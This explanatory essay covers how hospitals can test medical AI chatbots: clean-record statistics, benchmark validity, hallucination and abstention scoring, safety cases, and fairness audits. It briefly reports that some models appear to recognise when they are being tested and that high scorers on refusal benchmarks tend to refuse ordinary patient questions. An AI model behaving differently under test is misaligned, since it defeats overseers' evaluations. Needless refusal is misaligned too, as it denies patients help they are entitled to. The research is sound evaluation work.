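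The same paper multiplies each model's failure rate by the number of queries a service expects. A rate of 0.1% means about 100 failures in 100,000 queries. The estimate depends on what counts as a failure. The model GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1%.

### What a clean record shows

A chatbot that passes 250 test cases without a failure may still have a true failure rate above zero, because a rare failure may not have come up. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of passing n cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians use as the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. For 250 cases the limit is about 1.2%, and a chatbot that failed that often would pass all 250 only about one time in 20.

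Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, medical writers first discussed it in 1975, and regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that did not occur in a drug's trials.

| Clean, independent cases | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures a year at that limit, with 100,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
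| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 604 | 0.5% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The second row is a real result from *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), in which language models turned ordinary descriptions into a formal engineering notation and revised their drafts until they met its rules. All 604 cases ended without errors. The paper concludes only that the failure rate is below about 0.5% for cases like those tested, and the evidence supports no stronger claim.

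The first row matches the number of patients in the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot. Even if doctors had found nothing wrong with any of 250 renewals, that result could not have ruled out a rate of 12 bad renewals per 1,000.

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. A company that wants to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, and finds one failure, needs about 47,000 cases instead of 30,000. If it fixes the fault, it should start counting again, because the earlier cases tested a different system. Grading 30,000 answers at five minutes each would also take a clinician 2,500 hours.

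The rule also assumes that the testers notice every failure. When researchers report that a drug caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly they looked, in how many patients and for how long. If the graders of the 250 chatbot cases miss half of all failures, the upper limit doubles to 2.4%.

### When test cases resemble each other, or don't resemble real use

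The 250 cases might be 50 scenarios, each in five wordings. If a chatbot that fails on one wording usually fails on all five, the test is little more informative than one with 50 cases, and the limit is nearer 6%. 9,000 answers to 90 prompts show in detail how a model's answers to those prompts vary, but much less about how it will answer a new prompt.

A good overall result may also hide how little the testers know about a particular group. If only 30 of the 250 messages came from people writing in a second language, the upper limit on the error rate for that group is about 10%, even if none of the 30 went wrong.

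Tests of tasks with several steps need further assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests of whether an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, could complete something dangerous. Suppose the task has four steps and the agent has a clean record, meaning that it failed all ten tests of each step. At 97.5% confidence, those 40 results support the claim that the risk of completion is below 1% for up to 169 attempts, if every failure sends the agent back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support the same claim for only 10 attempts.

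Both figures depend on the assumption that, at every point in real use, the agent's chance of passing a step is no higher than it was in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and it can't be checked by the test itself. A hospital makes a similar assumption when it expects a chatbot's results on written cases to hold for its own patients.

The assumption can fail without any change to the software. Suppose a chatbot misses 2% of emergencies among fluent English writers and 20% among people writing in a second language. If second-language writers send 5% of the emergency messages in the test, the chatbot misses 2.9% overall. If the hospital then opens a clinic in a new district and their share rises to 40%, the chatbot misses 9.2%. Unfamiliar questions can have the same effect. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives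 the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which some models may get wrong because the question is unlikely to appear in their training data.

### Benchmarks that measure something else

A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence about what its designers set out to measure. A multiple-choice medical exam may be a valid test of medical knowledge but a poor test of whether a chatbot asks a worried patient the right questions.

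In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Among the benchmarks whose designers defined what they were measuring, almost half used contested definitions, which are common for ideas like harmlessness. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not tell whether one model's lead over another was more than luck.

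The choice of questions can also mislead. Bean and colleagues mention a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam doesn't predict how it will handle larger numbers. A medical exam could mislead in the same way if it leaves out the irrelevant details that fill real patients' messages.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the validity of 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. On safety topics such as bias and refusal, the rankings often agreed only weakly. The bias benchmarks may not be flawed, since "bias" covers several different problems, but a good score on one is weak evidence about the others.

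BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, seems to measure reasoning more than bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly about what the text supports. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. If a hospital takes a high BBQ score as proof of equal treatment, it may be relying mostly on evidence that the model reasons well.

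In one study, models that scored high on refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on benchmarks for unnecessary refusal. A buyer who sees only the first score could choose a chatbot that refuses to answer ordinary questions from patients.

### Leaked questions, silent updates and AI graders

Bean and colleagues found that 38% of the benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. This reuse makes it more likely that the questions were in a model's training data, which is the FDA's concern. A hospital can largely avoid the problem by writing new cases and keeping them private, but must replace them if the supplier sees them during testing. Some recent models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

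Repeated tests can also help catch the silent model updates that concern the FDA. *From Performance to Purpose* (Levinson and Feldman, 2026) includes consistency over time among the things an evaluation of a language model should measure. The hospital can run the same private cases every week, but counting errors may not reveal much. If an update doubles the error rate from 2% to 4%, the expected number of errors in 250 cases rises from 5 to 10. But about a third of the time, the new version will make eight or fewer, which might be mistaken for chance variation. Comparing the old and new answers case by case is more informative, because staff can see what changed even when the total barely moves.

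Because human grading is slow, testers often use another language model to grade answers. The grader may share the faults of the model it is grading. If both learned the same outdated drug dose, the grader will mark a dangerous answer as correct, and adding another 10,000 test cases will not correct that error.

Desai and colleagues provide indirect evidence that AI grading affects results. Two benchmarks were more likely to rank models alike if both used an AI grader than if both tested the same concept. The cause may be the answer format rather than faults that graders share with the models, since the benchmarks with AI graders also asked for free-text answers. Still, the finding is a good reason to have clinicians mark a random sample without seeing the AI's grades. If they find that the AI misses one failure in three, the hospital can correct its estimate or choose a different grader.

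### Must language models hallucinate?

Kalai and colleagues' proof about hallucinations concerns base models. Developers produce a base model through pretraining, which fits the model to a huge collection of text. They then adjust it in post-training to make it more helpful and accurate. A vendor might cite the proof to claim that no amount of testing or engineering can eliminate hallucinations, but it does not establish that for models that have been through post-training.

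It starts from a simpler task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements are valid examples from the training text, and half are plausible errors. Any language model can act as a sorter: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The theorem relates the rate of errors when the model writes to its rate of errors when it sorts:

writing error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

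V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible errors. For a birthday, E is large because 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities depart from the pattern of the training text.

A model can learn to tell correct spellings from mistakes because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen a person's birthday in training cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones and, by the theorem, must also generate errors. Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate on such facts should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear many times.

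The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, but real text contains many, so the true rate may be higher. The proof also requires δ to be small. Pretraining tends to keep it small, but post-training may not, and a product can avoid the errors the theorem predicts by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers only with a database of questions and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

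Other researchers state the limit more strongly in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which says that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination. OpenAI, where several of the theorem's authors worked, accepts in its summary *Why language models hallucinate* that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but denies that hallucination is inevitable. The difference seems to be largely about abstention. A system that must answer every question will sometimes be wrong. Allowing it to decline lets it avoid those errors if it recognises when to do so.

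The mathematics also simplifies what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala treats a statement as a fact only if it appears in the documents the training text came from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The later theorem allows a separate category of valid statements, but it treats a slightly wrong date and a fatal dose the same way. A model allowed to say "I don't know" can also still leave an allergy out of a summary.

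### Why scoring rewards a guess

Teaching models to abstain can reduce hallucination, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the problem has lasted because of how models are scored. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, so developers who choose between models by their scores will tend to choose the ones that guess.

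They tested this with 4,326 factual questions and four leading models from 2025. In one condition, each model simply answered. In the other, it answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The error rates below come from taking the reported scores without a penalty for errors and subtracting the scores with one.

| Model | Answering once: right | Answering once: wrong | With the check: right | With the check: wrong |
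|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check reduced wrong answers for every model, in three cases by about two-thirds. It also reduced right answers, so a benchmark that counts only right answers would make each model look worse with the check than without it. The experiment used default settings and does not fairly rank the four companies. Newer models may do better, but benchmarks that count only right answers would still reward leaving the check out.

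Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how testers will score it. If a wrong answer loses three points, a right one gains one and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. A penalty of nine points raises that threshold to 90%. When they stated these penalties in the prompt, all four models without the check scored below zero, which is worse than a program that always said "I don't know" would have done.

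That program would be useless to a patient with chest pain, so when a model in a clinic abstains, a person has to take the question. With the check, Gemini 3 Pro left about 30% of the questions unanswered and got 9% of all questions wrong. At the same rates, staff would have to answer about 300 of 1,000 patient questions, and patients would receive 90 wrong answers. The hospital's contract needs to limit both hallucinations and unanswered questions, because a supplier could meet the first limit alone by passing most questions to staff, and the second alone by guessing.

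### Safety cases and monitoring

Engineers in other fields bring scattered evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain that traditional safety engineering judges a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout and speed limits. They call this "downstream" safety, in contrast to "upstream" work on whether a general model might, for example, explain how to make a bomb.

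Imagine a chatbot that answers messages from adults recovering from hip surgery and alerts a nurse to anything urgent. The hospital's overall claim is that fewer than 1 in 100 urgent messages will go without a nurse's call within 15 minutes. Its safety case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot flags urgent messages | No misses in 600 urgent messages from past patients (limit 0.5%) | Near-duplicate messages, or graders who overlooked failures |
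| A nurse calls in time | No late calls in 1,000 unannounced drills (limit 0.3%) | Drills only on quiet days |
| Test patients resemble future ones | Comparison of age, language and type of operation | A new clinic or patient group |
| The tested version stays in use | Contract requiring notice of updates, and weekly retests | A silent update |

The two limits add up to 0.8%, which is below the hospital's 1%. Each holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. The last column may be even more useful than the calculation, because it lists the events that should make staff reopen the case. The argument depends as much on the nurses as on the chatbot.

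A supplier benefits from a favourable conclusion, so someone independent should try to refute the argument. The hospital should also write down in advance what result would make it switch the chatbot off.

Monitoring shows whether the assumptions still hold after launch. It can also cover more messages than any affordable test could. A service that receives 100,000 messages a year handles 30,000 in under four months, which is enough in principle to detect failures that happen once in 10,000 messages. But real patients suffer those failures, and the hospital has to find out about them. If the chatbot wrongly treats an infected wound as normal, no alert appears in the log. Staff could look for such cases by comparing unflagged messages with later readmissions.

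Complaints are a poor substitute, because nobody knows how many patients had a problem and said nothing. Drug regulators recognise this difficulty, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that their guidance advises against using the rate of voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

Monitoring also needs a planned response. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) proposes tracking error rates for each group of patients, with automatic escalation or a return to an earlier version if the gap between groups exceeds a set limit. This is a design rather than a field trial, so it doesn't show how quickly such triggers would catch a fault. Setting the limit in advance prevents a common failure, in which staff watch a number get worse because nobody has decided when to act.

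### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a stronger position than most safety engineers. In *AI safety is not a model property*, an AI Snake Oil essay publicised by the Berkman Klein Center (2024), they argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about AI safety by looking at a model alone. Their main example is a phishing email, which may simply ask the reader to open a link. The harm lies in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

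The argument is convincing for misuse, the essay's main subject. Narayanan and Kapoor say it applies less strongly to bias and accidents, and they explicitly exclude overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, a problem for which they think studying models makes sense. The essay therefore does not support dismissing tests of a medical model.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements either way don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They want developers to train models to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material, because such material is harmful however it is used.

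An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute uses Hurricane Katrina to illustrate why context matters. After the levees failed, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The essay criticises safety cases that rest mainly on what a model cannot do, and notes that long conversations can weaken a chatbot's safety training. A test made up of single questions would miss this effect.

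Testing can more easily show that a model is unfit for a high-stakes use than that it is fit. A hospital that finds a model inventing doses in a tenth of its answers has enough evidence to reject it for unsupervised dosing advice. Even if the model invents none in 30,000 answers, the hospital still has to find out whether patients give it their correct weight and whether staff notice when it flags a case for review.

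### Disagreements that more testing can settle

Suppose the hospital's committee is divided over the hip surgery chatbot. A statistician says 600 messages are too few. A nurse expects her colleagues to respond more slowly after a month of false alarms. A patient representative thinks a failure rate of 1 in 100 is too high for people with an urgent problem.

More testing can address the statistician's concerns. The hospital can collect more messages, add patients whom the first test left out, replace questions that may have leaked, and have clinicians check the AI grader. These steps are possible in principle, though for very rare failures they may cost more than the chatbot is worth.

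Testing the chatbot on another 10,000 messages won't answer the nurse's objection, which is about how people use it. The hospital would have to try it on a ward during real shifts, where staff have to deal with false alarms. Trials have shown that users can change a system's performance considerably.

The patient representative may accept every figure and still object. Evidence can inform her view, for instance by showing that a limit of 1 in 500 would mean twice as many false alarms, but someone must decide whether that limit is worth the extra false alarms. The same kind of decision is implicit in the penalties for wrong answers. Choosing a penalty of nine points instead of three means treating a wrong answer as three times as bad, compared with no answer. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would reflect likely real-world harm, but call this impractical for general benchmarks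 because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A hospital has one application and a known group of patients it can consult, so it can choose the penalty much better than a benchmark's designer can.

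## What fairness means for a language model

Even if a hospital and its patients agree on how many errors a tool may make, they still have to decide how those errors may fall on different groups. Researchers have proposed several definitions of fairness for this purpose, and a tool can satisfy one while failing another.

### Five definitions and one example

A hypothetical tool reads the notes of patients with chest pain and flags those who should have an invasive heart test. A hospital tries it on 3,000 men and 3,000 women, then finds out by other means which of them had serious heart disease.

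| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease (base rate) | 900 (30%) | 300 (10%) |
| Flagged, with the disease | 720 | 240 |
| Flagged, without the disease | 480 | 160 |
| Missed | 180 | 60 |
| Share of all patients flagged | 40% | 13.3% |
| Share of sick patients found | 80% | 80% |
| Share of healthy patients flagged | 22.9% | 5.9% |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 60% |

The simplest definition requires equal selection rates, meaning the tool flags the same share of each group. The tool fails this test of fairness. To pass, it would have to send more healthy women for the medical test or leave more sick men without it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this definition suitable for jobs and college places, where equal proportions may be desirable or legally required, but hard to justify for predicting crime. It is just as hard to justify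 in a heart clinic. Equal selection rates can also hide bad treatment, as Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Fairness Through Awareness*. For example, a tool could flag 20% of each sex by choosing the sickest men and picking women at random.

Equal error rates require a tool to miss the same share of sick people in each group and to flag the same share of healthy people. The chest pain tool meets only the first requirement. It misses 20% of sick patients of either sex, but a healthy man is almost four times as likely as a healthy woman to get an unnecessary invasive test.

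Calibration requires a score to mean the same in every group. Among patients to whom the tool gives a 60% risk, 60% of the men and 60% of the women should have the disease. For a yes-or-no flag, the nearest equivalent is predictive parity, which requires the same share of flags to be right in each group. The tool meets this requirement, but the absence of a flag implies a different risk for men and women, since 10% of unflagged men have the disease, compared with 2.3% of unflagged women.

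Individual fairness, which Dwork and colleagues prefer, means treating similar people similarly. Someone first sets a distance between every two patients for the task, from 0 (alike) to 1 (very different), and the tool's chances of flagging them may differ by no more than that distance. If cardiologists put a man and a woman with nearly identical symptoms and test results 0.05 apart, and the tool has a 70% chance of flagging him, its chance of flagging her must be between 65% and 75%. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that finding a justified distance is one of the hardest parts of this approach. They suggest a regulator or a civil rights organisation might set it, and they want it to be public so that people can challenge it.

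A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a car insurer. In the example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also tend to prefer red cars, although they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges careful drivers of that race even though it never uses race, so leaving out the sensitive characteristic is not enough. The insurer needs a causal model of what else would have been different if the person had belonged to another group. For a woman with chest pain, that includes whether an earlier doctor would have ordered more tests for a man with her symptoms, which few hospitals could determine.

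### Why the definitions conflict

The best-known conflict between these definitions arose over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants and found that both claims were true. She also showed that, because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended, a program that met Northpointe's standard could not have had the same error rates for both groups.

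The proof takes a few lines. Call the base rate p, the share of sick patients that the tool finds TPR (the true positive rate), and the share of its flags that are right PPV (the positive predictive value). Among N patients, pN are sick, and the tool finds TPR × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false alarms. Dividing by the (1 − p)N healthy patients gives the false positive rate:

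false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

- Men: 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.8 = 22.9%
- Women: 0.1/0.9 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.8 = 5.9%

When PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, different base rates lead to different false positive rates. If the hospital lowers the men's false positive rate to 5.9% while ensuring that 60% of flagged men still have the disease, the tool can find only 21% of the sick men. If the hospital instead flags more women until their false positive rate reaches 22.9%, at most a third of the flagged women will have the disease, even if the tool finds every sick woman.

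There are two exceptions. If the base rates are equal, the formula gives both groups the same false positive rate. If prediction is perfect, PPV is 1 and the false positive rate is zero for everyone. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. Its three conditions are calibration, the same average score for sick people in each group, and the same average score for healthy people in each group. All three can hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is nearly true. The size of the conflict therefore depends on the gap in base rates. With rates of 11% and 10%, the tool's false positive rates would be 6.6% and 5.9%, a difference few people would call unjust.

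Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies equally to scores that people assign, so showing that an AI tool violates one definition of fairness does not show that it is less fair than the nurses who did the job before.

The base rates may also be wrong. Kusner and colleagues give the example of neighbourhoods that record more arrests because they have more police. If doctors have tested women for heart disease too rarely, the true rate among women may be well above the recorded 10%, and a tool that matches the records will underestimate their need. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes a healthcare algorithm that used patients' past costs as a stand-in for illness and so systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients.

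### When the output is free text

A language model may write a referral letter instead of producing a flag, and may also summarise notes and answer patients' questions, so the hospital has no single score to compare between groups. Two letters can recommend the same test, but one may say that the patient "reports" severe pain and the other that she "claims" it. A summary may leave out a warning sign, or people who write in a minority language may get vaguer answers.

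Differences in how a model describes patients can lead clinicians who later read the text to treat them differently. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, a study of AI-generated nursing care, notes that labelling women as "demanding" may skew decisions about their symptoms. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, warn that a model may give the same answer for two patients but add assumptions about one patient's lifestyle or willingness to follow treatment. A test that compares only the final answers would miss those assumptions.

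Testers can still apply the definitions if they first choose something in the text to count. Clinicians who do not know a patient's group could mark whether each letter mentions every warning sign, and the hospital could then compare omission rates across groups. The hospital would need separate measures for tone, readability and refusals, and a model might do well on one and badly on another.

Automated grading is quicker but cruder. In Purkayastha and colleagues' study, an AI grader raised 3,128 flags for stereotypes and put 1,932 of them in a category called "Other", and no clinician checked them. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used three AI judges to score 11 models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average harm score than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its worst 5% of answers scored slightly higher than Gemini's worst 5%. The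 scores do not estimate harm in real use, and a model can get a low score by refusing to answer. Even so, they show why a hospital should read the worst letters as well as check the average.

### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general-purpose language model cannot be fair in the senses researchers have defined. Developers cannot keep sensitive characteristics out of the training data, because ordinary writing is full of them, and models can often guess an author's age, location and gender from a few posts. Deleting these clues also damages the meaning of the text. If a text explains that Alice had an easy trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal, removing "Portugal" also removes the hint that she went to Brazil and spoke Portuguese.

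Group fairness requires some rate to be equal across groups, and that rate has to be measured in a definite population. A chatbot that anyone can ask about anything has no such population, and Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no non-trivial model can be fair across all populations. What counts as fair also depends on the use. A lender may have to ignore gender, while a doctor may need to know a patient's sex and pregnancy status. Even two fair components can form an unfair system when the output of one becomes the input of the other.

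A hospital does not need a model that is fair to everyone at everything. The chest pain tool has one task, a known group of patients and an outcome that doctors can check. Anthis and colleagues largely agree, since they recommend evaluations for specific contexts. They also acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically, and "impossibility" seems a strong word for what is mostly an argument that making a general model fair is too big a job. But the argument is a good reason to distrust a developer who calls a general model unbiased without saying for whom and for which task. A narrow use also does not avoid the conflict over base rates, which the chest pain tool faces because more of the men have heart disease.

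### Changing only the patient's identity

Most experiments on bias in language models use a simple counterfactual test. The tester changes a word such as "man" to "woman", leaves the rest of the case alone and compares the answers. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Instability Floors* that this measures only how the model responds to the words and does not answer the causal question that Kusner and colleagues ask. The test can still expose a fault, because an irrelevant word should not change a patient's treatment.

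Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each presented with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a summary from the researchers' own institution, reports that the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and were more likely to recommend no further testing for low-income patients. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a later review, the models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups.

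More care is not always better, because an unnecessary invasive procedure can injure a patient. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that changing the prompt reduced GPT-4o's bias in only 67% of cases.

Testers also have to allow for models that give different answers to the same case. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented cases through a clinical AI agent ten times each and found that two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. This variation makes some alarming results hard to interpret. Purkayastha and colleagues found that adding a patient's race and sex to exam questions changed 20.3% of 5,400 answers, which is within the range that Bellibatlu and colleagues found from random variation alone. The result is also hard to interpret because the method used to add patient details could describe a newborn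 as a 45-year-old.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real bias as noise. Suppose a model recommends the heart test for a man in 60% of runs and for an otherwise identical woman in 50%. Two runs of his case disagree 48% of the time and two runs of hers 50%, an average of 49%. One run of his case and one of hers disagree 50% of the time. The ten-point bias therefore raises the rate of changed answers by only one point. Bellibatlu and colleagues prove that a bias raises this rate by its own square, which here is 0.1² = 0.01. Testers are more likely to find the bias if they count how many changes favour each patient.

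The direction of the differences in ratings proved important in Young and Matthews's triage study. They gave five models male and female versions of cases based on a Boston hospital's emergency records and collected 374,275 urgency ratings. The two versions got different ratings in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. For DeepSeek-V3.1 the rate was 12.0%, and it only fell to 11.9% when the researchers removed name, age and gender, which should have made the two versions practically identical. Much of the 12.0% was therefore probably noise. But with the details included, the female version got the less urgent rating about twice as often as the male one. In chest pain cases, the female version was rated less urgent 91 times and the male version 10 times. With the details removed, the differences favoured neither sex.

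The same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, looked fair when measured by calibration. Among patients it rated equally urgent, the share who were later admitted to hospital, were transferred or died differed between women and men by at most 1.3 percentage points. A hospital that checked only calibration would have missed the bias against women.

Hiding the patient's identity did not reliably help. It cut the share of ratings that changed from 11.7% to 0.5% for Gemini-3-Flash, with little loss of accuracy, but the share rose from 43.8% to 63.5% for Nemotron-3-Super. Telling the model to be fair nearly quadrupled the share for GPT-4.1-Nano. A hospital should test either remedy on its own model before adopting it.

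### Tests of more recent models

Newer models have done better in tests for racial and sex bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The requests combined 12 profiles each from hiring, lending and medical triage with 40 names that suggested different races and sexes. The models rated each profile, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked profiles against each other. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of comparisons. Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.11 of a place, an effect at least comparable to that of any group of names.

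The study could have missed small biases, especially in the lending and triage rankings. It used only names to signal identity, and the models often identified the test. When the researchers showed them sets of identical applications under different names and asked what the request was for, the models answered that it was a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They rarely did so when the applications also differed in quality, so those comparisons are more convincing.

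*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports a similar result for 17 models, mostly smaller ones, tested on 56 pain cases. None of the 1,386 comparisons between patient groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and any difference in pain ratings was smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids was weaker because one part of the study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

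Responses varied much more from model to model than from patient to patient. Depending on the model and its settings, 6% to 93% of responses gave a white male patient the higher opioid dose. The hospital's choice of model may therefore affect a patient's treatment more than the patient's race does. If hospitals in poorer areas buy different models from those in richer areas, that could create a gap between groups that no test of a single model would reveal.

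The two newer studies do not show that the biases Omar and colleagues found have disappeared, because they varied only race and sex, while some of the clearest differences in 2025 concerned sexuality, housing and income. In their pain study, Young and Matthews mention another audit in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use harmfully changed patients' priority in emergency care, while race, language and insurance did not. Results also depend on the model and the task. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), Indian names had no overall effect on hiring scores, but some pairs of model and job showed signs of differences. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, reports that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication.

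### When a difference is clinically justified

Some differences in how a model treats groups are medically justified. A doctor choosing a drug or a scan has to consider whether the patient may be pregnant, and a model that gave everyone the same advice would be dangerous. Young and Matthews therefore left 22 sex-linked cases out of their comparison of male and female triage ratings.

Fairness is harder to judge when groups differ statistically. Suppose that, among chest pain patients with otherwise identical notes, 12% of men and 8% of women have heart disease. A tool that ignores sex might give everyone a 10% risk, which is too low for the men and too high for the women. A tool that uses sex can be calibrated for both, but its answer will change when a tester swaps "man" for "woman". Whether that change is a fault depends on how good the evidence is for the difference in rates.

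Similar reasoning about race has a bad record. The pain study cites research in which half of a sample of white medical students and residents believed myths about how Black and white bodies differ. Those who believed the myths gave lower ratings to a Black patient's pain. Language models learn from text that contains such beliefs, and *Same child, different risk* cites a study in which four commercial models repeated debunked race-based medical claims. A difference is therefore not justified just because it is common in medical writing.

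Bellibatlu and colleagues propose that, before the test, researchers write down which direction of difference would be clinically defensible for sensitive combinations of characteristic and decision, because somebody can usually think of a medical excuse for the result afterwards. They also propose that clinicians define a range of acceptable actions for each case. If two painkillers are both reasonable for a broken wrist, choosing the weaker one is not an error, but a model that regularly chooses it for women and the stronger one for men still treats them unequally.

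Social circumstances can also justify a different plan. A nurse may arrange dressing changes at a clinic for a patient with no clean place to do them. Homelessness alone is a poor reason to order a psychiatric assessment. According to the review of Omar and colleagues' study, neither clinical reasoning nor established guidelines supported the differences they found.

### Which inequality matters most

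Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one definition of fairness over the others, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Someone has to choose a definition for each use, and a sensible place to start is how a wrong output would affect the person concerned.

Missed heart disease can kill, while the invasive test carries a smaller risk. The hospital might therefore insist on equal miss rates and accept more unnecessary tests among healthy men. In benefit fraud detection, where false alarms hurt honest families, equal false positive rates should take priority. If the same kind of flag brought a family extra help instead, a false alarm would do little harm, and the main concern would be families the system overlooked. Calibration matters most when a doctor sees a percentage and acts on it, because the same percentage should mean the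 same risk for men and women. In hiring, selection rates matter more, partly for legal reasons.

Even after the hospital has chosen equal miss rates as its fairness rule, following the rule can work against patients' interests. The chest pain tool misses 20% of sick men and 20% of sick women. Suppose a new version misses 10% of the men and 15% of the women. It breaks the rule, but in the hospital's trial it would have found 90 more sick men and 15 more sick women. Keeping the old version to preserve equality would leave both sexes worse off. Most patients would probably choose the new one, though the women could reasonably ask the hospital to find out why it works less well for them and to set a date for closing the gap.

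## Which fairness standards the law imposes

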